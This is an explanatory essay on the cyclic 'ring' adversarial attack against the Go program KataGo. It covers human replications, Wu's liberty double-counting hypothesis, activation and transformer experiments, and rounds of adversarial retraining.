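The handicap also makes the attack harder to set up. The bot's stones surround the inner group from the beginning, and the eventual capture has to make up for a much larger deficit. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine had encircled the bot's group, but the encirclement had many gaps. The bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones, but it did neither. A sound opponent would have punished such a loose encirclement, so Pelrine wasn't outplaying the bot in any ordinary sense.

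### Other players and other programs

Pelrine's games show that a person can carry out the attack. They are weaker evidence that one person can teach it to another, because he belonged to the team that found the attack and worked out the plan himself from the records. Other players' results are better evidence of whether it can be taught.

Wang and colleagues report that players outside their team have repeated the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent, is not open-source, so people can evidently learn the attack on a public program and use it against a private one. The team also pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving each nine handicap stones.

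The weakest player known to have reported success was ranked 5 kyu. Amateur Go ranks run from around 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan, and each rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. A 5-kyu player is a decent club player who would need about five handicap stones for an even game with an amateur 1 dan, and KataGo is far stronger than a 1 dan. The report comes from *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread that RobertJasiek opened, where another member mentioned that a 5-kyu player on a different server had described a successful attempt two months earlier.

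This evidence is weak because it is second-hand and omits the number of failed attempts and how long the program spent on its moves. But it bears on the idea that a person can keep only a short plan in their head. "Surround the ring" is a short instruction, and a strong player uses years of skill to carry it out. If only experts could make the attack work, much of the plan would lie in their expertise rather than in the instruction; a 5-kyu player has much less expertise to add.

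People also seem to transfer the attack between programs better than the adversary does. Without retraining, the adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, while Pelrine won six of nine against Leela Zero. The comparison is rough because Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits a move against the adversary and a tenth as many against Pelrine, though he did beat it once at 100,000.

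A plausible reason for the gap is that the adversary chose its moves by using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and those predictions were repeatedly wrong against other programs. Wu points out in RobertJasiek's thread that the sequences needed to bring out the fault may differ from program to program, even though the programs misjudge the rings in the same way. A person who understands the plan can change the sequence, whereas the adversary kept choosing moves as if its opponent were KataGo. This suggests that the exploit depends on the ring and not on peculiarities in KataGo's replies.

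### Neither strength nor strangeness explains the wins

The adversary's rank of 17 kyu and its losses to Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, show that it is not simply very good at Go in some unfamiliar way. Wang beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. He beat the earlier adversary, which tricked KataGo into passing, by more than 250 points in each of two games.

These tests were flawed because both adversaries chose their moves as though their human opponent were KataGo with almost no search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the opponent would have helped much, since the adversaries did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

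A sceptic could still reply that KataGo can't handle bad play. It learned from games between strong copies of itself, so nonsense moves might confuse it.

Wang and colleagues tested something close to this with four simple scripts:

- Random plays any legal move.
- Edge plays random moves on the outermost free points of the board.
- Spiral also fills the board from the outside, but in a fixed anticlockwise order.
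- Mirror plays mirror Go across a diagonal of the board.

None of the four worked well once KataGo searched even four positions per move, but the trained adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Without any search, KataGo did have trouble. Edge won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network, and an earlier network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to both Edge and Random. These wins give the sceptic little support, because most of them seem to come from the fault behind the pass attack rather than from anything to do with rings. The scripts almost never won as Black, and their wins as White usually depended on the 6.5 points White receives for moving second. When the researchers added their rule against passing too early, nearly all the wins disappeared, and only Mirror still won occasionally.

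Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against KataGo at 8,192 visits on every board size it had trained on, from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19. It won only on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, the same sizes on which it builds a ring. It also plays weakly and strangely on smaller boards, but without winning.

An attacker who builds the ring must also capture it. The team's Go expert examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo and found a complete ring, or one missing a single stone, in each. In six of them, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it delayed or made a mistake and let KataGo rescue the stones, sometimes because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. Finishing the attack therefore takes some care, and an expert may well do it better than a 17-kyu program.

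### The same opponent without the trick

Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 gives an idea of how strong someone must be to beat KataGo by ordinary means. He had a two-stone head start, but in practice games against AI he had never won with two stones and had a chance only with three, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He lost the first game badly. KataGo's third move surprised him, and he said afterwards that his preparation had become useless within two moves.

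He then changed his approach, and in the next two games he simplified the position where he could and avoided fights. He won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and the third by 11.5. This is nearly the opposite of the cyclic attack, in which the attacker falls far behind and stakes the game on one huge capture.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* uses the phrase "3-hour match" in its headline. That matches neither Shin's limit of five hours a game nor the length of the series, since the second game alone took about four hours and 50 minutes.

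上观新闻's *申真谞赢了AI，但这场“人机大战”的争议比胜负更精彩* (2026) reports some critics' objections that the organisers had not used KataGo's strongest settings and that its 20 seconds a move might be too short. Wang and colleagues mention that ten million visits take more than an hour on a fast home computer. At that rate, KataGo would make at most about 55,000 visits in 20 seconds. The match computer had four graphics cards and probably ran a different network, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that KataGo made tens of thousands of visits a move. KataGo might well have beaten Shin with more time, but that would not have changed the basic comparison, because Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions a move.

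Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, while Pelrine, a strong amateur, could give away nine and still win. The programs weren't identical, and KataGo had several more years of training by the time it played Shin. But the gap is so wide that playing strength can't plausibly explain Pelrine's wins, even allowing for differences between versions.

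The match may also help explain why nobody had used the exploit before. 羊城晚报 observes in its report on the second game that when an AI leaves an unsettled group alone, its opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. Strong players therefore prefer to avoid a fight, which is sensible because the program is nearly always right. The cyclic attacker has to assume instead that KataGo is ignoring its ring because it has misjudged the position. KataGo came out in 2019 and many professionals train with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. Players who had learned to trust the program when it left a group alone would have had little reason to test whether it was wrong.

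### Ke Jie's advice to play the fool

In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described a simpler method. He said people can now beat Go programs by acting stupid rather than by real strength, according to 网易's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！靠的不是硬实力是强行扮弱智 装傻欺骗AI* (2026). 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026) describes the livestream in which he gave the details. He said that researchers had set very stupid programs against strong ones, and that people could do the same. They play chaotic moves, the AI follows along, and it is slowly worn down, even with a head start of nine stones. He thinks the AI loses because it doesn't understand what its opponent is doing.

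Much of this matches the trials. The adversary is a weak player, people learned the attack from it, and Pelrine won after giving a nine-stone handicap. Ke was also right to call the weakness a bug and to say that exploiting it doesn't take a very strong player.

However, "play the fool" is not enough to beat KataGo. With four visits a move, KataGo could handle a script that picked its moves at random, and no play is more chaotic than that. KataGo goes wrong when the moves form a ring with a wall around it.

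Playing in a way that looks foolish does seem to help the attack. In a game that the team's expert analysed in detail, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary then played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps later, because a program that already dominates an area can safely ignore many of the moves played there. A person who copied the bad opening and the low moves exactly could still lose if they never built the encirclement.

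Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug. This can't be checked, but it is plausible, because several programs modelled on AlphaGo's successors misjudge rings in the same way. His claim that people can now beat the best programs is harder to assess. He didn't describe a particular game, and KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions and moved to a new kind of network.

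### How much skill and teaching it takes

Pelrine, an author of the research, played nearly all the games with a known score. His published results cover about 30 games. The wins are credible because the game records are public and he played most of the games against a bot that his team didn't control. But they leave open how well an ordinary player would do, since Pelrine is an expert player and knew the adversary's games better than almost anyone. Other players' successes were reported individually, and those reports leave out the people who tried and gave up.

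His opponents were also fixed programs with no memory of earlier games, so the 14 wins measure how reliably the attack works on one unchanging program, not how long it would keep working against an opponent that could learn from its losses.

No controlled study has measured how much skill or teaching the attack requires. A simple study could recruit players at, say, 15 kyu, 5 kyu and 3 dan, and give half of each group a page that explains the ring and the other half only Ke's advice to play chaotically. Everyone would then play the same number of games against the same program at the same number of visits. The researchers would count captured rings as well as wins, since a weak player might capture a ring and still lose on points, as even Pelrine once did. If the 15-kyu players with the page captured rings and those without it did not, the explanation would account for the difference. If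 only the 3-dan players succeeded, the attack would still be human-executable, but it would depend on a good deal of Go knowledge that the page leaves out.

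## Edited positions and network activations

When KataGo loses a ring, many things could have caused the error: the ring is large, it has an enemy group inside it, KataGo is far ahead, and the opponent has been playing oddly for a hundred moves. Researchers can separate these possible causes by making minimal edits, changing only one feature of the position at a time and checking whether the error goes away.

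KataGo is well suited to studying edited positions because anyone can set up a position by hand and see the network's estimate of who is winning, along with a map of which player it predicts will own each point.

### Breaking the ring

Wu had known since about 2020 or 2021 that Go programs misjudge large rings. In RobertJasiek's forum thread, he describes editing many positions by hand. He made or broke a connection, filled an eye, or added or removed a liberty, and watched how the ownership map changed. The large error appeared when he added a connection that closed a group into a ring. It did not appear when a group merely surrounded enemy stones, and it went away when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside stayed trapped.

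The sketch below shows how a single stone can do this. On the right, the ring's top right corner has changed from O to X.

```
closed ring        broken ring

X X X X X X X      X X X X X X X
X O O O O O X      X O O O O X X
X O . . X O X      X O . . X O X
X O . X X O X      X O . X X O X
X O . . . O X      X O . . . O X
X O O O O O X      X O O O O O X
X X X X X X X      X X X X X X X
```

On the left, 16 O stones form a ring with six liberties, all inside it. On the right, the remaining 15 stones are still one group with the same six liberties, but it now has two ends. The three X stones in the middle have four liberties in both positions. They cannot get out through the new gap, because stones connect only along the lines and the X stones on either side of the gap touch only diagonally.

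Wu's edits also suggest that KataGo's ownership and value outputs go wrong together, because he saw the error in the ownership map. This is evidence against the possibility that the ownership output marks a ring as lost while the value output still predicts a win.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questioned whether rings fully explain the problem, since KataGo copes with simpler groups whose liberties lie inside the group. Wu replied that this supported his view, because KataGo solves those problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one. He had also tried rings whose liberties lay mostly outside and rings that shared most of their liberties with the inner group, and KataGo misjudged both kinds.

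Wang and colleagues made more tightly controlled edits. They built one position by hand and closed or broke a ring in it by swapping the colours of the marked stones. The swap did not change the score, any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which altered the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo judged the two boards in each pair very differently, although the correct judgements were almost the same.

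So closing the ring causes the error, and neither the size of the group nor an opponent's strange play can explain it. But Wang and colleagues also found a game in which KataGo misjudged a ring that was one stone short of closing, so the network may be responding to stones that are connected in practice as well as those that touch.

### How a network could count the same liberty twice

Wu's explanation starts from the convolutional network that KataGo used at the time. Each layer recalculates the numbers stored at every point of the board from the 3-by-3 block of points around it, so information moves only one point per layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. KataGo also has a few steps that share board-wide averages and maximums, but these wouldn't show which liberties a running count already included.

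A group can stretch across the whole board, so the network needs many layers to count the group's liberties. Wu suggests that each layer learns to take the count arriving at a stone from one side, add any liberties next to that stone, and pass the total to the other side. If a count of three arrives from the east and the stone has one liberty to its north, the layer passes a count of four to the west.

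Take a row of four stones, A to D, with one, zero, two and one liberties of their own. Once the counts have travelled the length of the row, they are:

| Stone | Its own liberties | Count from the left | Count from the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | none | 4 |

Every stone ends up with a count of four, which is correct, and further layers change nothing because the counts stop at the ends of the row. The method also works on a chain with branches, because only one path connects any two stones and each liberty can therefore reach a stone by only one route.

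A ring has no ends. In the closed ring sketched above, suppose that each of the six liberties belongs to one stone for counting purposes. After 16 layers, the clockwise count has gone all the way round and includes all six liberties, and so does the anticlockwise count. Each stone's total is now 12, plus any liberty of its own. Nothing marks these liberties as already counted, so they go round again. After *k* laps, the total at a stone with *ℓ* liberties of its own, in a ring that really has *L*, is

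$$\ell + 2kL$$

After two laps, or 32 layers, a ring with six liberties appears to have 24 or 25. The count for the broken ring settles at six after 14 layers. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had about 40 main layers, enough for two laps of this ring.

The network should handle very small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, without difficulty. A few layers can cover the whole shape, and such rings are very common in training.

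The arithmetic above is a simplification, and Wu did not claim that KataGo computes exactly these sums. He said he was more than 70% confident that something like this was going on, and that the main reason for the fault was a convolutional network trained on too few rings.

A miscount of liberties can't be the full explanation. The network's input, which Wu designed, already marks groups with one, two or three liberties, including rings. If miscounting were the only problem, the network's win estimate should drop once a ring was down to three liberties. Yet the estimate often doesn't collapse until one move before the capture.

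The same double counting could happen with eyes, which would fit the late collapse better. If information about one eye travels round a ring and is counted as a second eye, the network would judge the group permanently safe. Having only two liberties would not signal danger, because a group with two one-point eyes and no outside liberties has exactly two liberties and is safe. The mistake would become obvious only when the input marked a single liberty. This is an inference from how the network is built and how it fails, and nobody has traced it step by step inside KataGo.

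### Two rules that ordinary games barely separate

Wu's explanation involves two rules for counting liberties. The correct one, which we can call the set rule, collects all the empty points next to any stone in the group and counts each point once. If *E(s)* is the set of empty points next to stone *s*, the number of liberties of a group *G* is

$$\left|\bigcup_{s\in G} E(s)\right|$$

The running-sum rule passes a number from stone to stone. The count that stone *s* sends to its neighbour *t* is

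$$m_{s\to t} = e(s) + \sum_{u\in N(s),\;u\neq t} m_{u\to s}$$

Here *e(s)* is the number of liberties credited to *s*, and *N(s)* is the set of stones of the same colour that touch *s*. The condition *u ≠ t* stops a count from going straight back to the stone it came from, but the count can still return by a longer route.

The running sum also needs a small correction where a group bends. In the sketch, the empty point in the bottom left of the interior touches two stones of the ring, so the rule must count it for only one of them. This is easy for a convolutional network because the point and both stones fit inside one 3-by-3 block. Avoiding double counting on a large ring is much harder, since the network would have to keep track of which liberties a count had already included. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write a procedure to explore a network of connected points but forget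 to record which points it has visited, so that it works on every branching structure but fails on loops.

The running sum is simpler to carry out than the set rule, although the set rule is simpler to state. Ordinary games do little to train a network toward the set rule, because the two rules, like "plus" and "quus", agree on nearly every case the network meets. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare in professional games. According to Wu, a notable one appears only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

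Even when a ring appears, the rules often lead to the same move. Suppose the ring has six liberties and the running sum gives 24. Both rules predict that the ring will win the capturing race if the enemy stones have four liberties and lose it if they have 30. Their predictions differ only when the enemy stones have between six and 24 liberties, which happens regularly only against an opponent like the cyclic attacker.

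### A network that isn't limited to its neighbours

If the fault comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that passes information differently might not have it. Wu had said that a transformer "could go either way", and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points. In each layer, a step called attention lets every patch use information directly from every other patch, however far apart they are. The network had 16 layers and learned from its own games, using the equivalent of 563 days on one graphics processor.

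With 65,536 visits a move, the new program reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. The project's web page *Vision transformer* describes the loss, in which the program fell behind in the Flying Dagger opening. Unlike KataGo, it had not trained on specially added positions from that opening.

The program still lost its ring-shaped groups. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary that Tseng and colleagues had adapted from the original cyclic one. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at 65,536 visits. He had set up his bait by move 56, and the program could not save its ring after move 208.

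The researchers also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings for comparison. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploited was not specific to transformers.

Tseng and colleagues considered whether 16 layers were too few to judge the whole board, so they looked at smaller boards, where the task should be easier. The transformer still lost rings on 13-by-13 boards and misjudged a ring that they built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. They think a slightly deeper network would do no better, but they do not rule out that a much deeper one would.

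They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. The experiment refutes the claim that the weakness requires a convolutional network, but it doesn't show that Wu was wrong about how it arises in KataGo's convolutional network, because two networks can compute the same wrong answer in different ways. A transformer could also learn a running sum. Attention lets it compare distant stones directly but doesn't require it to track which liberties it has already counted.

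Still, a cause common to both kinds of network is more plausible than two unrelated ones, which favors the other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of rings in training. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may settle on a flawed way of judging groups and never meet an opponent that exploits it. The transformer also shared KataGo's input features and output layers, so these may also have contributed.

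Architecture may still affect how severe the fault is. The small convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Tseng and colleagues present a network that alternates between the two designs. They describe it as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to some rings. KataGo itself moved to transformers in 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. However, AI Sensei sells analysis with the new network, and its claim is about fights in general, not rings.

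### What changes at layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for where in the convolutional network closing a ring affects its activations. Each main layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 grid with one number for every point on the board. They gave the network two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without, and compared the numbers layer by layer.

The two sets of numbers were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels stood out in a pair of positions built by hand and in a pair from a real game.

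The researchers then kept the position with the ring and compared the original network with a later version trained on ring positions. The same channels differed again, so retraining had changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, without closing the ring. The channels no longer stood out, which shows that they weren't simply reacting to any small change.

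These channels may carry KataGo's estimate of who is winning rather than detect the ring. That estimate changes dramatically when the ring closes, so any layer that carries it must change too. The channels also shift across the whole board and, as Wang and colleagues observed, change sign depending on whose turn it is, which fits an estimate of who is winning better than a map of where the ring is.

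One pair of positions is evidence against this reading. In that pair, the ring was safe and its owner was winning whether or not the ring was closed. The channels still differed between the two positions, though by less, so they seem to respond at least partly to the ring itself.

The error may also start before layer 26, which Wang and colleagues warn may not be the root cause. When they compared the original network with the retrained one, the differences became pronounced from around layer 21. If Wu is right, the false count should build up gradually along the stones of the ring, and a search for channels that differ across the whole board could easily miss this change.

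The researchers also did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. They could have copied the channels' activations from the broken ring into the network while it evaluated the closed one. If KataGo had then recognised the danger, this would have shown that the channels help cause the error rather than merely reflect it.

The pairs were also unsuited to testing whether KataGo has the concept of a group in danger, because the ring was closed in one position and open in the other while the group's safety stayed the same. A test of whether any layer distinguishes doomed groups from safe ones would keep the ring closed and change whether it can survive, for example by adding a liberty. Wu had already made sets of positions like this by hand, with the same group but different numbers of liberties, to retrain KataGo.

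### Responding to a ring without representing it

Tseng and colleagues describe the fault more strongly, writing that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". Their evidence is that the programs keep losing to cyclic attacks, even after training on many examples. They did not look at the networks' activations.

Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the edited positions. KataGo judges a position very differently before and after the ring closes, whereas a network that carried no information about whether a group formed a ring would judge both the same way. Insensitivity to rings would have helped KataGo in these pairs, because the correct judgement is the same for both positions and KataGo usually gets the broken ring right.

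The running sum can also be read as responding to a ring without representing one. Its total grows because it counts the same liberties repeatedly, and no number in the calculation means "this group is a ring". Similarly, a bathroom scale with a sticky spring may give different readings in damp weather, but it doesn't measure humidity. If KataGo works like this, Tseng and colleagues are right that it lacks a usable representation of rings, even though rings affect its output.

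Alternatively, the network might detect rings correctly but use that information wrongly. Most large rings in its training games may have belonged to groups that lived, so it could have learned to treat a ring as a sign of safety. In that case, adding a ring detector would not help. The activation study fits both accounts, but they differ on how the size of the error should vary. The error from a running sum should grow with the number of liberties to recount and the number of laps the network's layers allow, while the error from a learned association between rings and safety need not depend on either.

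### Does KataGo judge life and death at all?

RobertJasiek raised a more basic objection to Wu's claim that several programs shared the same wrong generalisation about the life and death of groups. RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know that the programs were aware of such groups, that they had generalised anything about them, or what the generalisation was, and questioned whether the claim was just guesswork about a black box, since nobody had looked inside the networks and found the concepts.

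Wu replied in RobertJasiek's thread, "Definitely it's not proven!", but gave his reasons for thinking it likely. Researchers had studied image-processing networks in detail, and Go networks use the same operations. A colleague had looked briefly at KataGo's activations in unpublished work. Anyone can also add an eye or a liberty to a position and check the ownership map to see which stones the network now predicts will survive.

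Wu had also trained networks with too few layers to carry information across the board. When a long chain of stones had eyes at one end, these networks predicted certain survival for the stones near the eyes but not for the distant ones. In Go this is impossible, because connected stones live or die together. The predicted chance of survival fell with distance from the eyes, as it would if information about eyes passes from stone to stone.

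Wu's evidence answers part of the challenge. KataGo's ownership map changes correctly when eyes and liberties change in ordinary positions, so KataGo does sort most groups by whether they will survive. RobertJasiek is right that this doesn't reveal the rule it uses. The shallow networks come closest to revealing a rule, but they don't show a concept of a group that a player would recognise, since they predicted different fates for parts of the same chain.

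### What positive evidence of a concept looks like

Studies of other game-playing networks show what it would take to answer RobertJasiek fully. They commonly use a linear probe, which estimates a property from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If the estimates are accurate on positions the probe was not fitted to, the layer carries information about the property.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used probes on the network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so any human concepts in its network could not have come from human examples. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), they applied the probes at every depth of the network and at many stages of its training. For instance, information about the "bishop pair",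 the advantage of still having both bishops, was clearest in the middle to late layers and appeared only very late in training.

Go networks also represent concepts that human players use. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tested for these concepts using 10,000 games with written commentary. Patterns on the board were readable in early layers, while the ideas commentators mentioned were easiest to read in later ones.

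However, a network may carry information without using it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examined models that predict chess moves and probes that read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. An attack could lead the models to predict illegal moves. For models trained on the larger of two data sets, only 11% to 33% of these illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read out. The rest were illegal on that board too, but the models still predicted them.

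Interventions give better evidence of use. A good example is a study of ladders in Leela Zero, a Go program that Pelrine also beat. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty, chasing it diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge. The group escapes if the defender already has a stone in the way, called a ladder breaker. Leela Zero's input contains no information about ladders, so the network has to work them out itself.

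The researchers compared 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. They then ran the network on the boards without a breaker, but in the first five layers they replaced the values in a single channel with those from the matching boards with a breaker. This produced 79.9% of the full effect on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a probability of about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced only 15.7% of the full effect.

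No comparable result exists for KataGo's channels at layer 26, where Wang and colleagues observed a difference but did not intervene. Even the ladder result shows only a partial concept. The channel responds to the breaker whether or not there is a ladder on the board, it works for only one of the four directions a ladder can take, and the network was less accurate on ladders that started out unusually short or long.

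Research on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on the same principles, shows that a network can contain the correct answer without choosing it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how far it looks depends heavily on the position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed each layer's activations directly to the part of the network that chooses the move, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not.

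The correct move was usually a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

KataGo might likewise compute that a ring is doomed and then override that answer. In 97% of the chess puzzles, however, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher. On rings, KataGo's value output is wrong as well, and so, by Wu's account, is its ownership map. If an earlier layer does contain the right answer, neither output shows it.

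## Retraining and deeper search as tests of the fault

Trying to repair a fault can show what kind of fault it is. If KataGo has learned a nearly correct concept of a group in danger and misjudges only certain rings of stones, a few more training examples or a deeper search should fix the error, and the fix should carry over to rings it has never seen. If it has learned no general concept that covers rings, each repair should fix only rings like those in the new examples, and new variants of the attack should keep working.

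A successful repair would be hard to interpret because retraining changes the network. If KataGo stopped losing rings after retraining, this would show that it could learn the concept, but not that it had nearly learned it before. A repair that stops the old attack but not a similar one is more informative.

### Ring positions in KataGo's training

In mid-December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. He later added other ring positions that Go players had found online, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent, according to Tseng and colleagues.

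Even a small share of such a large training run is many games. By their figures, KataGo's training data grew by about 1.26 billion positions between the last network before the change and the network of May 2024. The totals on KataGo's training site average about 50 recorded positions a game, so the added positions came from roughly 25 million games. If 0.08% of those games started from ring positions, that is about 20,000 games, and if 0.3% did, it is about 75,000.

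The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues found that it won 119 of 2,050 games against the May 2023 network when KataGo played without search, and none of 50 at 32 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives almost the same result without search, with the adversary losing 1,882 of 2,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, for the equivalent of 1,155 days on one graphics processor. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

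Tseng and colleagues then trained a new cyclic adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May this adversary had almost stopped winning, and the researchers trained another, which builds a larger, oblong ring.

| KataGo network | Cyclic adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
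| June 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | The same one, after Wu's additions | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

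Each repair worked against the attack it was meant for, but each time, further training of the adversary produced a ring that KataGo lost. The attacks did not clearly become harder to find. The adversary with the larger ring needed 293 days of extra training on one graphics processor, compared with 1,098 for the one before it. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier run was slow partly because of its training schedule, so the shorter time is not evidence that KataGo had become easier to attack.

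### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training may have contained too few kinds of ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues started from the undefended 2022 network and trained KataGo against the original adversary until its results stopped improving. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times. In each defensive round, 18% of the training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play.

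All nine defensive rounds together took the equivalent of 282 days on one graphics processor, while the attacks took 5,114. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. It became somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The ninth adversary, which the final network had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like all the others, it captured rings. In the first round the adversary kept a small living group inside the ring, and in the second a very large one. By the seventh, the inner group contained kos, in which the players can take turns capturing single stones. The ninth adversary built a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues say these differences hardly matter to a human defender, since someone who can beat one attack can almost certainly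 beat them all.

The researchers also trained two adversaries from earlier starting points, without access to the intermediate networks. One won 81% of games when the final network used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how this adversary gets KataGo to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap of two empty points between them. If an opponent plays on one of the two points, the owner can play on the other and stay connected, so the shape is normally very strong. At the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects, as it would in most games, but this fills a liberty that the ring needed, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

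The other adversary begins by passing several times. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 5% when KataGo used 4,096. Both adversaries used 600 visits themselves, but searching slightly more than KataGo probably doesn't fully explain their wins at 512. The bamboo-joint adversary still won 13% of games with no search at all, which a weak player could not do without exploiting something.

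The remaining weakness does not seem to be limited to this series of networks. The ninth adversary also won 36% of games against KataGo's official network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits, although the adversary had never trained against that network and the network had learned from a different set of rings. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. The adversary trained against the official network won only 5% of games against the final network of the nine rounds.

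### The standard of human robustness

None of these networks was what Tseng and colleagues call **human-robust**. A system is human-robust if a person could never reliably get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions.

The person needs only "ordinary skill in the art", a phrase from patent law for someone competent but not a genius. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, but the person chooses what to do without knowing how the game would otherwise have gone. They must also succeed on purpose, so a beginner's needless defensive move that happens to stop a cyclic attack does not count.

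Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur taking over at the right moment would stop their attacks almost every time. Against the rings, the amateur could capture the inner group, which has few liberties and no way to escape.

However, a person whom the observer asks to step in at move 210 knows that something important is happening, much like someone solving a Go problem in a book. KataGo gets no such hint during a game. A fairer comparison would give KataGo the critical position and a very long time to think, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did in their search experiments.

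Failing the standard is also weak evidence of how general a fault is, because a program that misjudged only one rare kind of ring would fail, as would a program with no concept of liberties.

### Beating the retrained networks by hand

Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and tried their attacks himself, without computer help during play. The project's page *Positional adversarial training* gives the dates and moves. All these games were against the December 2023 network, which had already trained on rings for a year.

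The adversary first trained against that network was very hard to copy. It builds almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Pelrine failed more than 20 times against KataGo at 512 visits before winning on 19 May 2024. Besides reproducing the shape, he had to arrange a double threat, so that the move that endangered the ring looked like an ordinary attempt to cut off other stones. KataGo let him take those stones and then missed its last chance to save the ring. At 4,096 visits it misplayed the critical move in that game as well.

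The attack with the larger ring was much easier. On 4 July 2024, Pelrine used it to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He aimed for a big inner group and gave the stones around the ring plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early. KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 232, but Pelrine captured it at move 253.

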